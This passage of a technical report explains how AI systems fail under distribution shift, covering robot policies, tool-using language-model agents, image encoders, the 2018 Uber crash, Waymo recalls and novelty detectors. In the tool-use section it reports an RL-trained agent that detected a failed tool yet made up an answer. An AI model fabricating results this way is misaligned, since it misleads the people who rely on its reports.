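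Each change keeps the original goal, and people checked in six rounds that the altered tasks were still possible. The table shows the success rates of six of the policies, in percent. The middle six columns cover the static shifts.

| Policy | Unaltered | Layout and shape | Scene | Cameras | Timing | Robot | Wording | Static average | Runtime average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
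| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 44.1 | 82.0 | 46.3 | 0.0 | 66.5 | 94.6 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 60.7 | 83.9 | 43.3 | 0.8 | 85.0 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 | 65.1 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 94.6 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 56.9 | 89.3 | 70.8 | 4.2 | 82.5 | 93.3 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 43.8 | 84.7 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 87.5 | 90.3 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 52.2 | 86.1 | 35.7 | 86.7 | 98.3 | 97.1 | 68.7 | 81.8 |

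Across all 17 policies, static shifts lowered success by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points and runtime shifts by 16.7 to 32.5. A high score on the unaltered tasks did not guarantee robustness. FastWAM beat π0.5 on those tasks but did worse under both kinds of shift.

The effect of a change can also depend on when it happens. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the place to put the object moved before the task started, and 29.2% when it moved during the task. Camera changes did more harm before the start, when the success rate was 6.3%, than during the task, when it was 60.8%.

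Some of the largest drops have little to do with missing visual information. The timing shift, which can delay the robot's actions or change how often it replans, left 15 of the 17 policies at 5% or below. A camera that has moved may still show every object, but the relationship the robot learned between images and movements no longer holds.

The high scores for reworded instructions may not show that the policies use the instructions either, since a policy that ignores the wording altogether will pass any test of rewording. The researchers found that policies followed nearly the same path when meaningless tokens replaced the instruction. Jiang and colleagues found something similar when they named a new object in a familiar scene and robots went for the old one.

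Two other observations suggest that the policies repeat familiar movements. The policies still carried out the original grasp after the researchers had replaced or removed the target, and they reached for its usual place after it had moved. The paper presents these as examples and says they do not establish that memorisation is the cause. The observations also fit more than one of the four faults. The policy may have failed to encode the object's new position, or it may have encoded the position but not used it to guide the movement.

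One experiment gets closer to an answer by freezing the camera image. Just before a runtime shift, the robot's view stops updating for a while, and the researchers compare this with a normal live view. They measure how much more the live view helps during a shift than it does on an unaltered task:

G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen)

S is the success rate, with 1 for a shift and 0 for no shift. When the target moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of attempts with a live view and none with a frozen one. Without a shift, the figures were 97.1% and 45.6%, a difference of 51.5 points, so G is 5.4 − 51.5, or −46.1 points. Because success after a shift was close to zero with either view, the live view could add little, and the negative G does not mean that the policy ignored it.

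When an obstacle appeared in the arm's path, four of the five policies in this experiment did worse with live images than with frozen ones. Cosmos Policy succeeded 9.0% of the time with live images and 50.0% with frozen ones. The live images must have reached the policy and changed its movements, so the problem was how it responded to them. After an object had dropped, π0.5 succeeded 65.3% of the time with live images and 19.4% with frozen ones, so it could use new visual information to recover.

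Retraining results support the same conclusion for obstacles. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 800 demonstrations of altered tasks and 800 of ordinary ones. On tasks left out of this training, its success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with obstacles, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with shifted cameras. The quick gain on obstacles suggests that the camera images already contained the information the robot needed. But the fine-tuning changed both the visual part of the network and the part that produces movements, so the gain could have come from a new feature or from better use of an old one. Overall, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* provides strong evidence of performance drops but only indirect evidence about features.

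Results for combined shifts are harder to interpret. π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time when the object fit more tightly in its container, and 92.5% of the time when the object's colour changed. If the two shifts caused failures independently, it should succeed about 65% of the time when both apply, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. The other four policies succeeded between 9.2% and 12.9% of the time. A policy that always solved one of the eight tasks and never solved the others would score 12.5%. These similar scores from very different policies may mean that the combination made most of the tasks nearly impossible.

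### Language-model agents with altered tools

A language-model agent often acts by calling *tools*, programs that do things like look up an address or make a calculation. It reads each tool's name and description, writes a call, and gets a text reply. If this text contains everything the agent needs, a failure can't come from a gap in its sensors, so it is easier to see what the agent neglects.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one with *supervised fine-tuning*, which teaches a model to imitate successful examples, and the other with *reinforcement learning*, which lets a model try tasks and rewards correct answers in the right format. The researchers trained both versions until they did well on simple location queries and calculations, then changed the tools in ways that neither version had met in training.

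The clearest test keeps a tool's familiar name but changes its description to forbid using it. In training, the name always matched what the tool did, so the model could succeed without reading descriptions. In this test the name and description conflict, much as the paddle and the ball do in Pong. A related test replaces the names with meaningless labels such as "Tool_2A3D", so only the descriptions can help. The model trained by imitation made many more wrong calls in both tests, and became less robust as training went on. The model trained by reinforcement learning also lost accuracy, but less.

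Other changes affect the replies or the order of work. A reply may include a notice that a tool is obsolete and the name of its replacement. A tool that used to come first may now need the output of a tool that used to come second. In the last test, a necessary tool fails permanently and has no substitute, so the agent should report that it can't finish.

The table gives results for the original model and the imitation-trained one, which the researchers also trained on a mixture that included deliberately disturbed examples. The first three rows show the change in accuracy from unaltered tasks, in percentage points.

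| Test | Before training | After imitation | After imitation with disturbed examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar name, use forbidden | −29.8 | −50.4 | −4.1 |
| Reply redirects the agent to another tool | −8.5 | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| Order of tools reversed | −8.5 | −28.0 | −9.8 |
| Impossible tasks correctly refused | 12.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

Training raised accuracy on the unaltered tasks, so the original model's accuracy had less room to fall. The first two columns therefore exaggerate the harm done by imitation. This problem doesn't affect the fall in refusals.

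Reinforcement learning made the model better at following redirections, but reversing the order of the tools severely reduced performance with both methods. Both models often acted as if the old order still applied, although the description stated the new one.

The impossible tasks give the best evidence of what went wrong. After a fatal error, the model trained by reinforcement learning often wrote that the tool seemed to be unavailable, then made up an answer anyway. It had clearly detected the failure, so a missing feature cannot explain the made-up answers. Lv and colleagues attribute them to a reward that was designed as if every task had an answer and gave no credit for stopping.

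The imitation-trained model answered without mentioning the error. The paper attributes this to a failure of perception, but the evidence doesn't establish that, because a model can encode an error message without writing about it. Only a probe or a similar test of the model's internal activity could show whether it had encoded the message. Adding only examples of refusal to the training data raised correct refusals from 0.2% to 99.2%, which suggests that the model could easily recognise a fatal error once its training required it to.

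The study covers one small model from 2024 in a simplified setting, so it is better evidence about the two training methods than about how often today's much larger agents would fail.

### Details that an image encoder discards

Many systems that answer questions about images use an *image encoder* to turn the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model takes as input along with the question. Developers often train the encoder first, then freeze it while they train the rest. If the frozen encoder gives two images the same numbers, the language model cannot tell them apart, just as a policy cannot separate two states with the same features. Information theory extends this to details that are only partly lost. Let X be the image, e the encoder, h any later component and Y the detail, such as whether a dog faces left or right. Then I(Y; h(e(X))) ≤ I(Y; e(X)), where I measures how much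 one quantity reveals about another. Later processing can make the detail easier to use, but cannot add information about it from the image.

An encoder might drop such a detail because its training goal doesn't require it. CLIP, a popular encoder, learned to match images with their captions. Captions seldom mention which way a dog is facing, so an encoder can match images and captions well without recording the dog's direction.

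In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for losses of this kind. They collected pairs of images that CLIP represented as nearly identical but that a second encoder, trained on images without captions, distinguished. For each pair they wrote a question whose answer differed between the two images, and a model got credit only if it answered correctly for both. A model that cannot tell the images apart scores zero if it always gives the same answer to the same question, and 25% if it guesses at random. People scored 95.7% and GPT-4V, then a leading model, scored 38.7%. Newer systems have since replaced the models in that study, so its scores don't measure what current models can see.

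This test targets a feature gap more directly than the robot and tool-use tests, because the researchers chose the images by how the encoder represents them. It still doesn't prove that a feature gap caused any particular error. When the encoder's numbers for two images are nearly identical, a later component may still be able to learn to use the small difference. The language model can also answer wrongly even when the encoder has captured the necessary information. This was true of most errors about colour, material and shape in the two small models that Veikherman and colleagues probed.

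## Self-driving cars and objects outside their categories

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. This is one of the few real accidents with a record of how the machine represented its surroundings from moment to moment. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

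The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software reported no sensor failures on the trip. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead and the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The software tracked her until the crash but did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

### Four rules for predicting a path

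The software predicted an object's path from its *goal*, which depended on the kind of object, and its *tracking history*, the places where the software had already located it. Four rules mattered in Tempe:

1. The software labelled every object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.
2. An object labelled "other" got no goal. The software treated it as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
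3. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's observed velocity, but only while it kept detecting the person and kept the label "pedestrian".
4. When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and treated it as new.

The table shows how the software represented the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Effect |
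| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | No history, so no velocity |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | History lost again |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Car continues |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane | History lost at each switch |
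| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | History lost again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Car continues |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software recognises an emergency |

The first loss came within half a second. When lidar picked her up as "other", the software had a new object with a single known position. Working out a velocity from positions takes at least two of them:

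v = (x(t₂) − x(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁)

The software had the object's position at only one moment, and its rule for unknown objects effectively assumed that they weren't moving. At that moment, it would have represented a woman walking towards the car's lane and a box lying in the same spot identically, as unknown, motionless objects outside the car's path. This is called state aliasing. The car drove on, which would have been safe if the object had been a box.

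The "vehicle" and "bicycle" labels also led the software to miss that the woman was crossing the road. The software assigned a goal to any object with one of these labels, and if the object was in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to travel along that lane. Whenever one of these labels lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would move up the left lane, parallel to the car.

Losing the history can't fully explain the failure. The software kept the "bicycle" label from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough for a person to walk about a metre and a half, yet it still predicted a path that stayed in the left lane. The published timeline doesn't show how the software weighed the goal against the history, but it suggests that keeping the history would not have been enough if the software gave too much weight to the wrong goal.

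The rule about crosswalks never applied to her directly, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB links that failure, too, to a design that made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks. But because of the rule, a single correct label would not have solved the problem. Switching to "pedestrian" would have erased her tracking history without assigning her a goal, so the software would have needed to keep the label long enough to measure her velocity again.

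This fault is closest to a representation gap, of the four kinds described earlier, because the sensors captured her movement and later processing discarded it. The boundary between the kinds is partly a matter of convention, since the car did record her earlier positions but the part that predicted paths didn't use them.

A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the crash could still have prevented it. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let deceleration increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. A rough calculation from the logged speeds puts the car about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, when the software was predicting that a bicycle would travel up the next lane. One second later, only about 28 metres remained, which was too short a distance to stop within those limits.

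The people running the tests knew that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks, but their software did not account for it. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way, and the operators' training covered it.

Uber's crash record gave little warning of the Tempe crash. In the 18 months before it, the company's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car hit something in only two.

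### Braking, the operator and the company

The rules explain why the car recognised the danger so late, but several other safeguards also failed. When the software detected the emergency, it began what Uber called *action suppression*. For one second, or until the operator took over, it held back from braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

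After that second, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. It was too late to prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little. By the same rough calculation, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact, within the software's limits, would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 mph. Uber later let the deceleration build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. An earlier correct prediction would have helped much more.

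The operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up a second before impact, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

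The investigators blamed the operator only partly for her inattention, because people are poor at supervising automation that rarely fails. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. About five months before the crash, it had begun replacing the two operators in each car with one. It had no safety division and no manager solely responsible for assessing the risks of road tests. The NTSB listed these weaknesses as contributing to the crash, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

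Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking, because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but it suggests that a second, independent detector could have made up for the gap in Uber's software.

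### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later. Two of its changes directly addressed how the software represented objects. The software could now give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. Uber also removed action suppression, let the car brake hard to reduce the impact of an unavoidable crash, and left Volvo's safety systems on. It put a second operator back in each car and lowered its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph.

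When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, the car classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of the original impact. It predicted her path correctly and began braking more than four seconds before that time, which prevented the crash. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it already knew about. It also tested many changes together, so we can't tell from the result how much the new goal or the retained history contributed. Recognising her as a pedestrian by itself removes much of the original problem.

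Uber reported no rise in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but this result covered only speeds of up to 25 mph. It may not hold at 45 mph, where the software has to react to objects much farther away.

### Waymo's flooded roads and closed freeways

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless robotaxis. When it recalls them, usually by changing their software, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. These reports describe what the cars did and sometimes part of the reason, but they contain nothing like the Tempe timeline, so they support far fewer conclusions about features.

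On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable" flood water and drove on at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) describes cars that may slow and then drive into standing water.

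The car slowed in response to the flood, so some feature must have registered the water, and the failure appears to have been in how the car responded. The filing leaves the cause field blank, so it doesn't explain why the car failed to stop. The car may have lacked a finer distinction, such as between shallow and deep water, or it may have had all the information it needed and handled it badly.

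As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads at times and places with an elevated flood risk. Such a restriction can prevent the failure without correcting the car's features or policy, as long as the company can predict where the risk will arise. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

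The recall over closed freeways involved 3,871 vehicles and at least two groups of incidents. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which the company's cars "did not recognize" ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

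Waymo says the Bay Area events may have happened because its software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a decision error and the second a recognition error. Waymo kept this wording when it amended its 17 June filing on 2 July, by which time every affected car had the new software.

Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. Because these changes addressed both possible faults, their success would not show which one had been responsible. The Phoenix events are better evidence of a recognition failure, though it is unclear from the filing whether the software missed the signs entirely or detected them without identifying what they meant.

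### The school-bus recall and whether the fix worked

US traffic laws generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for such a bus, then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives an unusually specific explanation.

The software already had a function for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and it moved the car on. The function had not caused this before the release.

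The cars had detected the buses and were yielding to them. One rule required the car to wait and another required it to move, and a change elsewhere in the software produced new predictions that made the second rule apply where it shouldn't. For that rule, the effect was much like a distribution shift, although nothing on the road had changed. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that waiting for the bus took priority.

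Incidents continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. There was no crash.

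The November update could not have prevented this, because it only affected what the car does after identifying the signals as on. Asking a person is a reasonable way to resolve uncertainty, but the car's behavior then depends on that person's answer. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

NHTSA opened a new investigation covering 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026. The regulator will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

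That fact doesn't yet show that the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the investigation. If there had been 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 20 in the twelve months after it, two-thirds would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to about 1.7. The later incidents might also have different causes, as the one in Austin seems to.

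News reports on the investigation also mention 19 violations recorded by Austin's school district. These are weak evidence about whether the fix worked, because an NHTSA official had already cited the same number in an email to Waymo on 24 November 2025 (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), a week after the update was complete. Waymo says in its defence that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, as happened in the first event that Waymo traced to the 2025 fault.

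### The incidents in proportion

In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. Waymo linked 12 citations to the school-bus fault, all within about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. It reported no collisions from that fault, but NHTSA opened a separate investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

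In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo said its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians was one-twelfth that of human drivers. This is the company's own figure, and such comparisons depend on matching the roads and conditions in which the cars and people drive. Still, small differences in method would be unlikely to explain a gap that large.

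As with the rare ambulance, a good overall record does not rule out repeated failures around stopped school buses. Human drivers are not a high standard here, though. In Austin on 12 January, one self-driving car and five vehicles driven by people passed the bus. A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped school buses each group encountered and how many it passed illegally.

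## Why the agent often raises no alarm

A driving agent that has never seen an ambulance could still act sensibly if it detected something unfamiliar and slowed down or asked for help. Developers try to make this possible with *novelty detection*, which scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Detectors usually compute these scores from the agent's own features, so they can miss an unfamiliar situation when those features leave out what makes it unfamiliar.

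Most of the research uses image classifiers rather than agents. The limit also applies to agents, because a policy that assigns probabilities to actions works much like a classifier that assigns them to categories.

### Three common novelty scores

Let φ(x) be the features of an input x, usually the activity in the last layer before a network's output. For each category k, the network multiplies the features by weights and adds them up, giving a *logit*. The *softmax* function then turns the logits into probabilities:

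ℓₖ(x) = wₖ·φ(x)

pₖ(x) = exp(ℓₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ(x))

The first score is the *maximum softmax probability*, maxₖ pₖ(x), and the second is the largest logit, maxₖ ℓₖ(x). A low value of either suggests that the input is novel. The two scores can give different results because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (2, 0) and (10, 8) both give a maximum probability of 88%, although the largest logit is 2 in the first case and 10 in the second.

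The third score measures how far the features are from those seen in training. A common version is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category average μₖ:

D(x) = minₖ (φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ)

Σ records how much the features vary within a category, so a given difference counts for more in a feature that usually varies little. Other versions use the distance to the nearest few training examples. In either case, a large distance suggests that the input is unlike the training data.

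Researchers often set a detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the share of novel inputs it also accepts, which this report calls the miss rate. Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that the detector ranks a random novel input as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5.

### An ambulance with the features of a van

Suppose a classifier sorts vehicles into cars and vans by length L and height H, in metres. Cars average 4.5 by 1.5 and vans 6 by 2.5. In both categories the standard deviation is 0.5 for length and 0.25 for height, and the two vary independently. The logits are

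ℓ_car = 12 − L − 2H

ℓ_van = L + 2H − 6

| Vehicle | (L, H) | Maximum softmax | Largest logit | Distance D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery van | (6.5, 2.5) | 99.3% | 5.5 | 1 |
| Ambulance with flashing lights | (6.5, 2.5) | 99.3% | 5.5 | 1 |
| Large family car | (5.25, 2) | 62.2% | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| Articulated lorry | (12, 4) | Over 99.9% | 14 | 180 |

Because of state aliasing, the ambulance and the van have the same features φ(x), so any score computed from φ(x), including the ones above, is the same for both. No threshold on such a score can flag the ambulance without also flagging the van.

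The scores also differ in which other vehicles they flag. The distance score easily flags the lorry, while the other two scores rate it as the most familiar vehicle in the table. The family car gets the lowest confidence, although it belongs to a known category.

If we added a feature for flashing lights that was always 0 in training, apart from sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a reading of 1 would add (1/0.1)² = 100 to the ambulance's distance, bringing it to 101. The other two scores would barely change, because a classifier trained without flashing lights would put little weight on them.

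### How much real networks lose

Learned features are rarely identical for two different images, so a detector may be able to use small differences to flag unfamiliar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs. When they then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

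Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both familiar and novel images, which a real detector would not have, but it could not fully separate the two. With features from the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the classifier still fell more than 5% short of the maximum AUROC on a difficult set of new categories. They call this error irreducible. I think that is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

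Even when some features separate novel inputs from familiar ones, the features that don't can obscure the difference. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one kind of novelty did worse on others. A developer who doesn't know which kind of novelty the agent will encounter therefore can't choose the best directions in advance.

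The problem is severe when all the training images are of one kind. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network which keeps only the information it needs for classification will discard what those images have in common. For example, a network that classifies microscope images of colon tissue doesn't need to represent that they came from a microscope. Real networks discard less, but when Yang, Kar and colleagues used maximum softmax probability to detect unfamiliar images with a colon-tissue network, it missed 38.2% of handwritten digits.

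The next table gives average miss rates, in percent, over ten such datasets. "Foreign images" are a different kind of image, such as street numbers shown to a satellite-image classifier. DINOv2 is a second, separately trained source of features.

| Detector | New categories, same kind of image | Foreign images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9 | 16.2 |
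| Nearest training examples, classifier's features | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Nearest training examples, DINOv2's features | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| DINOv2 check first, then classifier's features | 64.3 | 2.5 |

The second network nearly solves the problem of foreign images, but it makes little difference for new categories within the same kind of image. An ambulance on an ordinary street is closer to a new category, and every detector in the table missed about 60% or more of those.

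### Why an ensemble can agree on the wrong answer

An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained networks. Disagreement among them can serve as a novelty score, measured for example as

disagreement = H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of H(each member's probabilities)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose five networks give the delivery van probabilities of 99%, 98%, 99%, 97% and 98% of being a van. If none of them has a feature for flashing lights, and the ambulance otherwise looks the same, they give it the same five probabilities. The disagreement is then identical too.

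The five networks can have quite different features and still all leave out the lights. This shared omission is likely if they all trained on images without flashing lights. An ensemble helps when at least one member detects the difference, so adding networks that learn from different data or sensors should help more than adding copies trained the same way.

Adding more training data from familiar categories can even make this kind of score less useful. Li and colleagues tracked uncertainty over the weights of a network's last layer while it learned to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the plausible weights became more alike and novelty detection got worse. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) examines a related score, which measures how much predictions change after small changes to a network's weights, and acknowledges that it can fail when an unknown input closely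 resembles a known category.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Detectors catch many novel objects even though their networks never learned features for them. To explain this, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the *familiarity hypothesis* in 2022. They suggested that detectors based on logits mainly respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues later tested the hypothesis against deliberate attacks in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

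For example, a network trained on cars and vans may have features for doors and windscreens but none for handlebars. A bicycle gets a low logit because it has no doors or windscreen, and the handlebars contribute nothing. An ambulance has all the features the network uses to recognise a van, so its logit stays high.

Dietterich and Guyer first counted active features in a network trained on six of the ten categories of CIFAR-10 photographs. Images from those six categories strongly activated about 10 features on average, while images from the other four activated about 6.

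In one experiment, researchers trained a network on eight kinds of object and tested it on seven others. To find out which features respond to the object itself, they blurred the object and recorded which activations changed. On the 857 images of new objects, nearly all the variation in the novelty score came from features that normally respond to a familiar object and raise that object's logit. In the image with the strongest novelty signal, weak activation of these features lowered the logit by 6.2. The other three groups of features together lowered it by about 1.3.

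They also tested three predictions:

| Prediction | Comparison | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The largest logit works better than Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis → largest logit, CIFAR-10 | 0.597 → 0.883 |
| Hiding a familiar object makes it look novel | Clear → blurred familiar objects | 0.671 → 0.540 |
| Learning extra categories improves detection | 10 categories → the same 10 plus 80 others | 0.757 → 0.886 |

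The third result is encouraging for developers because the 80 extra categories did not include the novel ones in the test. The extra categories still gave the network more specific features, which unfamiliar objects were less likely to activate by accident.

The first prediction does not hold everywhere. Yang and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance missed far fewer foreign images than maximum softmax probability did. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) tests an electronic nose that identifies plant-root pathogens, and reports an AUROC of 0.971 for Mahalanobis distance on just five learned features, higher than for softmax scores from the same network. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) finds that forcing each category's features into a tight cluster harms detection, and gets better results from distances that combine several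 layers. The best score therefore seems to depend heavily on the features and the kind of novelty, and the poor CIFAR-10 result does not rule out distance-based scores in general.

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that the detector will miss a new object when a familiar one appears beside it, which would matter on a busy street. The familiar object activates all the usual features and keeps the largest logit high. They did not test this, but it follows closely from how the score works. They suggest finding the objects in an image first and scoring each one separately. That would help with an ambulance beside a parked car only if the first step picks out the ambulance and the ambulance's features differ from a van's.

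They also predicted that an attacker could easily make something new look familiar. Enevoldsen and colleagues confirmed this by making small changes to images of new categories. Their strongest attack reduced the AUROC of the largest logit from 0.83 to about 0.01, so the detector almost always ranked new objects as more familiar than known ones.

### Scoring what the features leave unexplained

One response is to check how much of the input the network actually used. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, do this with B-cos networks, whose whole calculation for a given input can be written as a single linear transformation. The transformation shows which parts of the input contributed to the result. Their novelty score is

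G(x) = 1 − cos(angle between x and its explanation)

Suppose an input has two numbers and the network uses only the first. The inputs (3, 0) and (3, 4) then have the same features, so any score based on those features is the same for both. The explanation also points along (1, 0) for both, but the method can distinguish them because it compares the explanation with the input itself. G is 1 minus the cosine between the two. The cosine is 1 for (3, 0), so G is 0, and 3/5 for (3, 4), so G is 0.4. The method adds G, with a weight, to an ordinary score based on the distance to the two nearest training examples.

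Sivaprasad and Fritz tested this on eight image benchmarks, training a network on one normal category at a time. Their method had the highest AUROC, or tied for it, on six. The paper reports an average of 95.3%, compared with 93.8% for the next-best method. However, its eight individual scores average 94.6%, so the gain is closer to 0.7 points than 1.5. On photographs of manufacturing defects, their method scored 89.3%, well below the 99.1% of a method designed for such defects.

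The researchers also report that the new score cut errors by up to 40%, but they describe these errors as missed anomalies in some places and false alarms in others. Their comparison used the best threshold for each test, which requires knowing the answers. They also chose which layer to examine based on the type of anomaly, which a developer often won't know beforehand.

### Recovering information the last layer ignores

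Sometimes a network computes a useful feature but gives it almost no weight for the category it chooses. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) calls this *attenuation*. For example, a network that recognises both vans and traffic lights might have a feature for bright lights but ignore it when recognising vans.

Suppose the first feature measures how van-like a vehicle's body is, the second measures bright lights, and the van category gives them weights of 1 and 0.01. A van with features (5, 0) gets a logit of 5, and an ambulance with features (5, 6) gets 5.06. The ambulance's lights raise the second feature from 0 to 6 but add only 0.06 to the logit, so they are hard to detect from the logit alone.

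COSTARR joins the original features to the weighted ones, making a longer list C(x), and compares it with the average list μ for the chosen category:

score = λ · ½(1 + cos(C(x), μ))

Here λ is the largest logit, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If (5, 0) is typical of vans, then μ is (5, 0, 5, 0) and the ambulance's list is (5, 6, 5, 0.06). The score multiplies λ by 1 for the van and by 0.88 for the ambulance, so a detector can now tell them apart.

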